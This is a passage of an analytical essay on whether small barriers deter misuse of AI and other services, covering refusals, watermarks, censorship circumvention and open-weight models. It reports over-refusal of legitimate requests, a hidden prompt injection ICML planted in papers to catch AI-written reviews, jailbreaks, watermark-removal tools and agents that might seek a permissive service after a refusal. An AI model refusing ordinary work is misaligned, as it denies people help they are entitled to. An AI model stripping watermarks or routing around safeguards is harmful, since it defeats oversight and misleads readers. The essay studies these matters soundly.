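Misuse probably didn't grow sixteenfold. The total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or came from countries where Claude isn't available, and it would also rise if Anthropic had more users or better detection. Most importantly, it counts accounts, not people, so a spammer who opens a thousand accounts and loses them all adds a thousand to the total and may return the next day.

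Users appealed about one in 29 bans in the first half of 2026, down from one in 20 a year earlier. That fits a rise in disposable accounts, whose owners have no reason to appeal, though it could also mean that fewer honest users bothered to. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed, up from about 3%, so at least that many accounts lost access for a time when they should have kept it.

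### People in crisis

Someone who is thinking about suicide may come back to the subject for hours without trying to outwit anybody, so they are neither a casual misuser nor an organised one. The safeguard they meet is often a suggestion to contact a crisis line, a doctor or a friend, and they can get past it just by declining and continuing to type.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how long chatbots keep advising a user with suicidal thoughts to seek outside help. In 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, the user turned down this advice ten times and then changed the subject. On average, chatbots repeated the advice in 55.5% of their replies while the user was refusing it, but the rate for individual chatbots ranged from 2.6% to 99.9%. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept giving the advice through nearly all ten refusals, and GPT-5.6 Luna through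 about eight. After the change of subject, the advice returned in 54% of all conversations but in only 1.3% of those with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

That measure alone is not enough to rank the chatbots. After the change of subject, Gemini asked whether the user was safe in under 1% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 91%. The four Claude models rarely recommended outside help once the user had declined it, but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as a source of support. This might keep a desperate person talking or keep them from reaching someone who could help more. Scripted conversations can't show which effect it has.

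When a suicidal user stops writing after a refusal, that doesn't necessarily mean the refusal worked. In a log, a suicidal person who closes the window looks the same as a bully who drops an idea, because neither sends another message. The refusal may give an impulse time to fade, but it may also leave the person alone in the meantime.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a paper on emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that repeating a refusal word for word does not remove the risk, and that the user either escalates or stops interacting. The paper recommends that a chatbot acknowledge the user's point of view and offer a next step along with the warning. That advice would matter much less for someone who wants help committing fraud.

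### What refusals cost honest users

Wrongful refusals have become rare on average, at least for the filter with the best published figures. Anthropic ran a new jailbreak filter on real Claude traffic in December 2025, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that it would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably right, so the share of queries wrongly refused must be lower. An earlier version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The new rate is per query and the old one is per conversation, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

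The 0.05% figure covers a single filter and excludes refusals by the model itself and by other filters. It is also an average, and some users are refused much more often than others. Someone who asks for recipes may go years without a refusal, while a security engineer may get one every week. In the competition for computer defenders described earlier, models refused about one legitimate request in eight.

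Refusing to discuss a harmful subject can also turn away people trying to protect themselves from it. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. A filter that blocked every conversation about scam messages would therefore stop more potential victims than fraudsters.

Whether honest users then leave for a more permissive product is mostly guesswork. They do dislike refusals. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on a site where people compare answers from two models. A model's answer normally won 36% of the time, but refusals on ethical grounds won only 8% of the time. Voting takes less effort than changing products, though, which means giving up a familiar tool and perhaps a subscription.

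*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) examined how people perceive refusals when the same question can have different motives. For example, someone who asks how to light a fire without matches may be going camping or trying to destroy evidence. But the study measured opinions, and people who resent a refusal may still keep using the same app.

Two findings suggest that some users do leave after a refusal. In a study of a bank's chatbot that Kireyev also cites, about 45% of the users who eventually abandoned it did so after a single failed exchange. Those failures weren't refusals, but they too left customers without what they had asked for. Many people have also used more than one chatbot. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 93% of weekly users had used ChatGPT, 36% Copilot and 21% Gemini. For someone with two chatbots on their phone, trying the other one takes less effort than arguing with the first, and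 it will sometimes work because safeguards differ between companies.

### The people no provider sees

A company can study the users who keep trying after a refusal, but it loses sight of those who give up or go elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot refuses a hypothetical 1,000 would-be fraudsters. Six hundred drop the idea, 300 download an open-weight model, and 100 keep trying on the same chatbot until investigators catch them. The company's report would describe those 100 persistent fraudsters. It would be the same if nobody had dropped the idea and 900 had downloaded the model, so readers couldn't tell from it whether refusals stopped 60% of the fraudsters or none.

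We can't learn from threat reports how often determined people persist, because investigators selected cases in which they had. Chat logs make persistence look rarer than it is, because anyone who disappears from them seems to have given up. OpenAI refused to help plan the Japanese campaign and found out what happened next only because the user came back with the paperwork. Most people who take a rejected request elsewhere have no reason to do that. Outside statistics don't fill the gap either. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and severe AI-assisted scams, blackmail and similar abuses are remain limited.

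Researchers could reduce this uncertainty using WildChat. The dataset includes a scrambled version of each user's IP address, so they could repeat Kireyev's comparison but follow each address for a week instead of one message. If people refused by chance resubmitted the request far more often than people who got an answer, that would mean many users who seemed to give up had only stopped temporarily.

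That would still miss anyone who changed products. To find them, researchers would need something like the browsing panel that tracked Americans from Pornhub to its rivals, with software that recorded when a chatbot refused a request and which AI service the person opened next. The software wouldn't have to store the requests, but without them researchers couldn't tell people with harmful purposes, such as fraudsters, from people with legitimate ones, such as nurses. The panel would also miss people who ran a model on a computer it didn't track, and those who most wanted to hide what they were doing would be the least likely to join.

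## Who bothers to remove the marks of AI text

Chat logs don't record what people do after they leave the chat, but text a chatbot wrote for them often turns up later in an essay or a report, where someone can look for signs that AI wrote it. Hiding those signs takes some extra work, and AI companies and their critics have argued for years about how many people would do it and whether a mark that almost anyone can remove is worth adding.

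### How a secret key marks a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next. A random number normally decides between them. Watermarking replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. Readers can't notice this, because each word still comes up about as often as before. A model that would have chosen "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20% of the time keeps those odds, as the blogger Goedecke points out in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*.

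Anyone who has the key can repeat the calculation later. Suppose, to simplify, that a passage contains 100 choices between two equally likely words and the key determines all of them. All 100 choices will then match the key. Text written without the key would match it about 50 times, and more than 65 times in only about one passage in a thousand.

Real text offers fewer free choices of wording, so the mark is faint in short passages, in code, and in statements that can be worded only one way. Southern reports that when OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, it recognised about 80% of marked 200-token passages (some 150 words) and 95% of marked 400-token passages. These passages were answers on subjects such as psychology, and the rates for mathematics were much lower.

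Rewriting weakens the signal because each word choice depends on the words before it, so changing one word can disturb the pattern in several places. In a separate OpenAI test, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

Detectors miss some marked text even when nobody has altered it, so the share of people who leave a mark in place is an upper limit on the share a detector could find. When OpenAI tested its mark in the EU's 24 official languages, it detected between 42% of texts (in Romanian) and 69% (in Spanish). It then strengthened the mark in the languages that did worst.

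### Why OpenAI held back

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls devising a watermarking scheme at OpenAI in 2022, perhaps the first for language models. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. A Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported that by August 2024 the scheme had been ready for about a year. One insider told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

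OpenAI said publicly that its watermark survived small changes, but that bad actors could trivially get round it by rewording the text more thoroughly. It also worried that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

Aaronson says the leadership's main concern was losing customers. The Journal's article, which Willison (2024) quotes, describes an April 2023 survey in which 69% of ChatGPT users thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. In a separate survey OpenAI commissioned that month, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one.

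The two reasons for holding back conflict somewhat, because few users would have needed to leave over a mark they expected to remove in a minute. The survey suggests that OpenAI expected even an easily removed mark to bother many customers, though some of the 30% probably feared false accusations or disliked the idea on principle. Respondents can also say they would use a product less without having to follow through.

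Willison, a programmer and blogger, argued, as critics of safeguards usually do, that a determined cheat could get around them. Watermarks might make sense if ChatGPT were the only good chatbot, he thought, but cheats could choose among several that left no mark, so a company that added one would lose customers and stop hardly anyone. His description was still fair a year later, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared models from five American companies and found that only Google's marked its text.

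### What the EU law changed

A rule requiring every company to mark its AI text removes the disadvantage of being the first to do so. California considered such a rule, but according to Aaronson it ended up covering only sound and pictures. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act also covers text. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that the rule applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output there, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

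New AI systems had to comply with the EU AI Act's transparency rules from 2 August 2026, four months before older ones. By the end of July, about 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) describes the code as a recognised way to show compliance. It exempts snippets of computer code and passages shorter than 200 tokens. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, notes that the law sets no clear standard for how well a mark has to work.

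Anthropic announced its text watermark in August, using a version of Google's method, and had no lasting way to separate EU text from the rest. OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain, and did find a lasting way to separate EU text. Google had already been marking text for about two years, and Search Engine Journal reports that its marks cover the Gemini app and website.

| Company | Which text carries a mark | Who can check a pasted text |
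|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, including regulators, news media and educational bodies |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT text in the EU; elsewhere, only the output of developers who switch the mark on | Approved research and academic institutions that study watermarks |
| Google | Text from the Gemini app and website | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, as of late 2025 |

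Google has published the software behind its text detection method, but outsiders don't have the settings that Gemini uses. Vappingo, a company that sells proofreading, notes that Google's public check accepts images, video and sound but not pasted text. Some accounts nonetheless say that Google has had a public text detector for years.

So the law has answered only part of Willison's objection. An essay copied from ChatGPT carries a mark if the student is in Madrid but not in Manchester. Even in Madrid, a tutor can check for the mark only if the university has access to OpenAI's detector, which OpenAI provides for watermark research, not for policing homework. People can also still use open-weight models that leave no mark. For now, students have more reason to worry about ordinary AI-text detectors such as Pangram, which don't need a watermark key.

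### Whether a little more effort is enough

In *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (2026), Mowshowitz applies the argument about levels of friction to watermarks. He worries most that the worst people will remove the mark, but he expects few cheats to bother, because raising the effort of submitting AI work "mostly does do the job". He counts it as a success if someone removes the mark by rewriting everything in their own words, since that person has then done the writing.

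His evidence is that anyone can use Pangram. A cheat could check a text, alter it and check again until Pangram classified it as human, but he says that almost nobody does this and that people get caught.

That observation overrepresents people who didn't check their text, because those who checked and passed look like ordinary writers. It also comes from watching people online, where being found out is usually no worse than embarrassing. A student who could fail a degree has a much stronger reason to spend ten minutes disguising AI text.

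Aaronson welcomes watermarks but says that anyone can remove them with a little extra work. Researchers have made progress on marking the meaning of a text instead of its exact words, and Aaronson hopes this will make removal much harder. But Falahati and Golab prove in *Fragile by Design* that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can both survive paraphrasing and stay imperceptible. One of Aaronson's readers objected that marks this easy to remove don't stop any real criminals. This is probably true of a propagandist who needs thousands of posts, but we can't infer much from it about a student with one essay due.

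Goedecke has a different reason for thinking watermarks will change little. Careful readers already recognise AI prose by its habits, and a suspicious reader who would use a watermark detector can already paste the text into Pangram, an AI-text detector. Goedecke expects people who now pass off AI writing successfully to keep doing so.

This goes too far, because the two kinds of detector detect different things. Someone who gets a model to avoid its usual style may evade Pangram, but the model still used the watermark key to choose its words. A watermark can also be better evidence because, as Goedecke wrote in an earlier post, a person is much more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to reproduce a watermark. But heavy rewriting defeats both methods, so a watermark adds little protection against anyone willing to rewrite the text.

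### Reviewers who walked into a known trap

The best test of whether people bother to remove the marks of AI text comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research. Its 2026 reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

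The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper that a language model would read but a person normally wouldn't see. It told the model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a paper being assigned any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They then searched the Policy A reviews for the phrases, and a person inspected every match.

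The trap caught 795 reviews containing text pasted from a model, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and the conference rejected all 497 of those papers. The trap was easy to avoid and had been public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The reviewers were machine learning researchers, who should have understood it better than most people.

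This strongly supports the claim that many people won't take even a small precaution, but it doesn't show what share they were. The 795 reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference, including those under Policy B, so the share among reviewers bound by the ban must have been higher. The trap also failed sometimes. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the trap worked 80% of the time, the 795 detected reviews would imply about 1,000 careless ones. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only some of the most careless use, and a reviewer who found the instruction or edited the answer could have escaped detection.

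Other estimates of AI use in reviewing are far higher than 1%. AI Productivity, a news site, cites an analysis that estimated 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, another large conference, were AI-written. It also cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI in peer review. But ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, so many of those reviewers had no reason to hide it. The gap between 1% and 21% therefore doesn't show how many reviewers evaded detection.

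To better tell whether a warning makes reviewers hide their AI use or write their own reviews, a conference could warn a random half of them about one trap and tell nobody about a second. If the warned reviewers avoided the first trap but fell into the second as often as the others, they had hidden their AI use. If they fell into both less often, the warning had made some of them write their own reviews.

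### Students and rewriting tools

Millions of students also hand in text with obvious signs of AI. Turnitin (2026), whose software universities use to check essays, estimated in February that AI had written more than 80% of the text in about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025. The figure was 3% in April 2023, but that estimate came from an older version of the detector, so the increase may not be exact.

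American students submit work that is flagged as AI-written more often than British or Australian students do. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that 19.4% of submissions at American universities passed Turnitin's 80% threshold for AI writing, and IT Brief UK gives 9.8% for Britain and 10.2% for Australia. The American sample contained 33 million submissions, so the software, which universities use, flagged about 6.4 million of them as mostly machine-written.

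Some of those students had no reason to disguise anything, because their teachers allowed AI or never checked for it. In a 2025 survey of American public school teachers with pupils aged about 11 to 18, 43% said they regularly used AI-detection tools and another 27% had tried them (cited in Fortune, 2026). About three in ten had apparently never used one, and their pupils who don't hide AI text may be judging the risk correctly.

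We know much less about the students who do hide it. Companies sell tools, often called humanizers, that rewrite AI text to look human-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested one on abstracts of academic papers. After the rewriting, Pangram and GPTZero, another detector, each missed more than 96% of the AI text. The tool's maker offers users their money back if a detector flags their text.

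The same company advertises more than 22 million users, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost nobody tests or alters their text. But this is a marketing figure, and it doesn't show how many users are students or how often they use the product. The company also offers a detector, so the total may include people who only wanted to check text. According to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025), Turnitin added a feature to detect the output of humanizer tools and called their easy availability a growing threat, though Turnitin also profits when universities worry about cheating.

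Honest students may use these tools too. In a YouGov poll reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026), three quarters of British students who use AI said they felt stressed that a detector would wrongly flag their work. A student who wrote an essay without AI might run it through a rewriting tool to avoid a false flag, and would then be counted among the tool's users despite having no AI use to hide.

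Good surveys of how many students use rewriting tools on forbidden work seem to be lacking. HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) found that AI use was nearly universal among 1,054 British undergraduates, but much of that use is legitimate. In a study described in Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, Stephen Gow and colleagues concluded that most students who use AI are honest most of the time and try to avoid handing in its direct output. Avoiding direct output could mean taking an idea from a chatbot and writing about it independently, or changing the chatbot's wording so that nobody can tell.

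Counts of people who were caught don't show how many people remove the marks of AI text. Suppose 1,000 students break the rules by handing in AI-written essays, and a detector catches 95% of the unaltered essays but only 4% of those rewritten by a tool.

| Students who use a rewriting tool | Caught in total | Caught despite using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 859 | 4 (0.5% of those caught) |
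| 500 of 1,000 | 495 | 20 (4% of those caught) |

In the second case, half of the cheats disguise their work, yet 96% of those who came before a disciplinary committee would not have done so. Mowshowitz's impression that people just get caught would seem right in both cases.

The Turnitin and ICML figures show that many people leave the signs of AI in place, and a detector can find these people even if determined cheats escape. The number who remove the signs is unknown. The share of people who leave them probably varies with the stakes, and it could fall quickly if disguising a text took one click. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports that free software for removing AI watermarks already exists.

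### Marks on honest writing

A watermark shows that a model chose some of the words, but it doesn't show that somebody cheated. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the English version carries the mark even though the argument is entirely the student's. Cases like this worried OpenAI in 2024, and they do the most harm to people who work in a second language.

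Proofreading usually leaves a much fainter trace. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may make too few changes for a detector to notice. The trace grows as the model rewrites more, and *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that a detector could flag a passage that a person mostly wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press office that uses Claude to tidy up its press releases and so leaves a sign of AI in them. To avoid this, Mowshowitz suggests asking the model to list the errors and then correcting them yourself.

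Style-based detectors may be less likely than watermarks to flag people who have only had help from AI. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites tests in which two such detectors caught 91–94% of text straight from a model but only 15–31% of human writing that a model had rewritten. A university trying to catch cheats would count those as misses, but they are the right result for a student who wrote the essay and used AI to improve the English. Mowshowitz likewise says Pangram rarely flags human text that AI has lightly edited, and accepts that watermarks may do worse in this respect.

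Text that no model has touched can match a watermark key by chance. The effect of OpenAI's 1% false positive rate depends on how many cheats the detector finds. Suppose a model with a watermark wrote 150 of 1,000 essays, about the share in Turnitin's data. The detector will wrongly flag eight or nine of the other 850. If it catches 95% of the AI essays, or about 142, then about 6% of the students it flags are innocent. If every cheat changes enough words to cut detection to 17%, it catches only about 25, and a quarter of the flagged students are innocent. Evasion therefore makes a detector less fair as well as less useful, because it catches fewer cheats but still wrongly flags the same number of innocent students.

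Institutions can demand stronger evidence before they accuse anyone. ICML's organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. Such a low chance of error is possible with a long text or a well-designed trap, but harder to achieve with a single paragraph.

People accused because of a watermark also can't check the result, because only the company has the key and few outsiders can use the detector. The companies have a reason to restrict access, since a cheat who could run the detector could alter a text until the mark disappeared. Mowshowitz says people don't do this with Pangram. Wider access would help both honest writers and cheats, and which group gained more would depend on how many cheats are too lazy to test their work.

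### When a detector finds nothing

A negative result is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short to carry a detectable mark, somebody may have rewritten it, or it may come from a model that leaves no mark. Each company's detector also recognises only that company's marks, so a text in which Anthropic's detector finds nothing could be unedited output from Gemini.

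Suppose a fifth of the essays in a class are AI-written, and a watermark detector finds half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. An essay that passes still has about an 11% chance of being AI-written, down from 20% before the check, so passing doesn't prove that a student wrote it.

Mowshowitz worries that cheats will use a missing watermark as a defence. If a university won't act without a watermark, a student who has removed it is safer than before the university had a detector. He answers that other evidence still counts, including Pangram and a teacher's judgement, and that deliberately removing a watermark shows the student knew the work was dishonest. That is true, but the university would first have to find out that the student had removed it, and text with its watermark removed looks the same as text that never had one.

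## Whether barriers wear off

A student who has worked out how to disguise one chatbot-written essay can disguise the next with much less effort. Most of the evidence so far covers people's first encounters with a barrier, or the first months after it was introduced. Whether a barrier keeps working depends on how much of the effort people have to repeat each time, and on whether someone else can do it for them.

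### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Users only have to install a VPN or set up a model at home once, but rewording a refused request may take just as much work the next time. The table compares two hypothetical barriers, one that takes an hour to get past the first time and no time afterwards, and one that takes two minutes every time.

| Number of uses | One-off barrier, average per use | Repeated barrier, average per use |
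|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 2 minutes |

If set-up takes F minutes and each use takes another r minutes, the average time per use over n uses is F/n + r minutes. If set-up takes an hour, someone willing to spend an average of two minutes per use should do it only if they expect to use the tool at least 30 times. One-off barriers therefore stop occasional users but hardly affect regular ones.

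A barrier that takes an hour to get past, but only the first time, is a poor defence against a fraudster who sends thousands of messages. It is a better defence against someone who would make a single fake nude of a classmate, because that person would have to spend the whole hour on one image.

Few people make this calculation. Some will balk at the hour even though they would have used the tool for years, so a one-off barrier may stop more people than the formula predicts. Others already have the tool for another reason, so the barrier adds no effort for them. For example, a VPN installed to watch foreign television will also get its user past a national age check.

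### China's block on Instagram

The best evidence on how people acquire such a tool comes from the Chinese government's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone still posting from there after the block had to be evading the firewall. The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% carried on.

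In the 2015 survey described earlier, only about one in six of the people who knew how to cross the firewall had ever done so. Instagram's users differed because they were already in the habit of using the app. Those who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left.

Some of them probably had VPNs already, but many did not. One VPN app went from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings overnight. The ranking doesn't show how many people downloaded the app, and Hobbs and Roberts's estimate that 8 to 16 million people crossed the firewall to keep using Instagram rests on rough guesses about how many used it before the block. Users also taught one another how to get around the block. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that at one point that day, members of a single forum were posting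 several new VPN tutorials every minute.

A VPN gives access to every blocked site, and the new users soon went beyond Instagram. The number of people in China opening Twitter accounts jumped by more than 600% that day, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. The protests don't explain the jump, because it came on the day of the block, three days after the protests began, and Twitter activity in Hong Kong, where the firewall doesn't apply, showed no similar rise.

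Almost 80% of the first accounts the new users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports figures, which suggests they had not come for politics. Yet by their second day on Twitter, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked also surged, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Those counts cover readers worldwide, but the surge probably came from new VPN users, because people who had owned a VPN for years would have had little reason to look up Tiananmen that week.

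Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It can occur when people simply want their photographs back, even if they aren't angry about censorship. The block cut Instagram use by nearly half, so a count of Instagram users would have made it look like a success. The formula given earlier also misses this effect. It includes the people a barrier keeps out and the harm they do elsewhere, but it is based on the assumption that the barrier doesn't change the behaviour of those who get past it.

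### When a block leads people to learn evasion

Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect under three conditions: the block is sudden enough to interrupt a habit, nothing similar is available, and the authorities rarely punish evasion. A sudden block is also more visible, because the government has less time to pass it off as a fault. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it in 2014, and Hobbs and Roberts suggest the slowdown may have been meant to wean people off it.

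They inferred these conditions mostly from one case and did not compare sudden blocks with gradual ones. Other cases fit reasonably well. Most Ukrainian users of VKontakte regained access to it, Russians learned to use VPNs when they lost access to Instagram, and British VPN use rose after age checks began.

A sudden rise in demand can have the same effect even if the barrier hasn't changed. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that people crossed the firewall for news of the pandemic and then came across unrelated material the government wanted to hide. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes a similar rush for information after a disaster in 2015. Roberts calls such moments the Achilles heel of friction. A barrier may stop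 nearly everyone for years only because they have no pressing reason to get past it.

The study suggests that launching an AI product with a safeguard is safer than adding one later. A user who has never been able to make a certain kind of picture has no habit to give up. X did the opposite with Grok when it gave people an ability for a few weeks and then withdrew it, although nobody knows how many of them then learned to use other tools.

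Whether a barrier wears off also depends on what people learn by getting around it. A rewording that gets one answer out of one chatbot may be useless the next day, but an altered open-weight model, like a VPN, stays useful for other forbidden purposes.

### Evasion as a ready-made product

Most people don't need to learn an evasion method if a specialist turns it into a product. Anthropic's text watermark gave specialists a reason to do this in August 2026 because it was a sudden, well-publicised change to something many people used every day. Developers released tools for removing it within days.

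The figures on the removers' popularity measure interest more than use. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported on 13 August that one project had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share software and star projects they like. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* later reported that the most popular remover had more than 14,000 stars and that American searches for watermark removers had risen by 60% in a week. Another developer claimed 8,500 users in a day, but journalists could not verify the figure.

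The first version of the most popular remover took about five hours to build, or about two seconds for each of its 8,500 users. When someone packages a workaround as a tool, that person does the work each user would otherwise have to do once, and the others only have to find the tool and trust it.

It is much less clear that the tools work. SC Media reported that some developers admitted their removers could not yet do the rewriting needed to remove a watermark in the choice of words. According to The Next Web, the most popular remover now attempts this but doesn't guarantee success. Few people outside Anthropic can use its detector, so most buyers and sellers can't check whether a tool works.

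The visible logo on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 is different, because anyone can see whether it has been removed. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that would remove it within minutes, and the three it tested all worked. A person who runs an essay through a faulty remover can't see that the watermark is still there, and may hand the essay in more confident than before.

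Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, expects the watermark to survive in everyday use. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) argues that most people who are neither technically minded nor criminal don't bother with dubious apps. This prediction seems sounder for office workers than for students, who are already served by a large commercial market in rewriting tools.

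*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 altered open-weight models published on a popular sharing site between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged each model an average of 2.4 times, mostly to make it run on ordinary computers, and these copies remain if the site deletes the original. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies.

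In November 2025 producers began using a tool that automated the alteration. Average output rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. But the number of apps built on altered models had started to climb months earlier, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs links this growth to easier installation, since the extra models came later. App developers apparently cared less about how many models existed than about how easily they could run one. The study doesn't compare these apps with apps built on ordinary models, which may also have multiplied, and it counts apps rather than users.

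Makers of abusive images have removed even more of the work. *From Celebrities to Anyone* notes that older face-swapping tools took considerable expertise, while commercial services now need only a photograph and a click. On the 4chan board it studied, people who request pictures don't need a tool, because a small group makes the pictures for free. The most prolific member of that group produced 780 of the 24,105 abusive pictures and videos in the data.

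About 56% of those files showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier research drew on a site that allowed only celebrities as targets. Easier tools probably explain part of the difference, since a user can now target someone from a single photograph.

Cost still makes a difference on that board. A short video can cost about 17 times as much to generate as an image, which the study gives as a likely reason why still images made up two thirds of the files.

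### Whether AI removes friction

An AI assistant could take over most of the work that makes evasion tiresome. It could search for a product that allows the request, open an account, reword the request until it succeeds and rewrite the result, all while the user does something else. The user would give one instruction instead of repeating these steps. Not knowing a workaround would also matter less, since the user could ask the assistant for one. On Mowshowitz's scale, many things that are now annoying would become nearly effortless.

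Some of the friction would remain. The assistant's attempts would still be tied to somebody's account, and a provider should find it easier to notice hundreds of automatic retries than two manual ones. The user might also have to pay for the second product.

There is some evidence that AI removes friction in ordinary life. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that AI-assisted applications had flooded the market for software jobs, so employers could no longer assume an applicant had made any effort. But applying for jobs is a legitimate activity, and this is an observation rather than a measurement.

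Rewriting text is the clearest case for evading safeguards. Mustafa Ocal, a researcher on AI detection, tells FIU News' *Will Claude's new AI "watermark" keep us all honest?* that Claude's mark will be very hard to remove from a long text, because a person would have to edit heavily or rewrite it. That might take a student an evening, but a second AI model might do it in a minute. The best-known remover does use another AI model, according to The Indian Express' *How developers are trying to remove Anthropic’s AI text watermarks*.

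10a Labs also found 110 projects that connect altered models to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical skill can use them by chatting. In these cases a developer built the product and the user went looking for it. There seems to be no published count of ordinary users whose assistant, after a refusal, found another product for them, so the claim that agents will make small barriers worthless is still a prediction. A company that runs an assistant could test it by recording how often the assistant moves to a second AI service after a refusal, and whether the user asked it to.

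### What could put the friction back

Assistants can also refuse, and in the UK fraud tests commercial models gave little usable help with openly criminal requests. But a request to vary the wording of an essay sounds innocent, even though Anthropic's usage policy, according to The Next Web, forbids passing off Claude's writing as human. There is therefore some evidence that refusals work when the purpose is obvious. They have hardly been tested on requests such as finding a more permissive app.

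App stores, search engines and payment firms could make packaged tools harder to find or buy. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* identifies app stores, search engines and advertising platforms as the places where people discover nudify apps, and cites a letter complaining that searches for such tools led to them without a warning. The study doesn't show how many users would give up if these companies added friction. Payment firms also can't restrict a board where people make the pictures for free. The closest test is the closure of MrDeepfakes after it lost a service provider, and activity on three other forums didn't fall. However, those forums served committed users, so the result may not apply to the casual users for whom app stores matter most.

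Sharing sites can remove altered models too. An account that made 11% of the copies in 10a Labs' data later disappeared from the site along with its models. 10a Labs doesn't report who removed it, or whether people downloaded the same models from someone else.

Common rules also help by leaving users fewer substitutes. The Indian Express points out that rewriting a text with a second model to remove its mark is likely to work only if that model doesn't add its own. According to Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde, quoted in The Next Web, the AI Act doesn't expressly forbid anyone to remove a mark, but it may require the provider of a removal tool to mark its output if the tool uses AI to regenerate text.

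Watermark coverage has widened. New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended its watermark to four older models in November. Nobody has shown that fewer people now remove the marks, and unmarked open-weight models remain available. The best support for common rules is still indirect. Britain's age checks, which covered all the largest pornography sites, seem to have reduced visits more than America's patchy ones did.

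Finally, defenders can renew a barrier. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change a filter for every user at once, and a packaged workaround may then fail for all its customers on the same day. Anthropic did this to deal with the jailbreak behind the shutdown of Fable 5. After each repair, some of the work of getting around the barrier has to be done again, but the specialists can do it and release an update that their customers can use with almost no effort.

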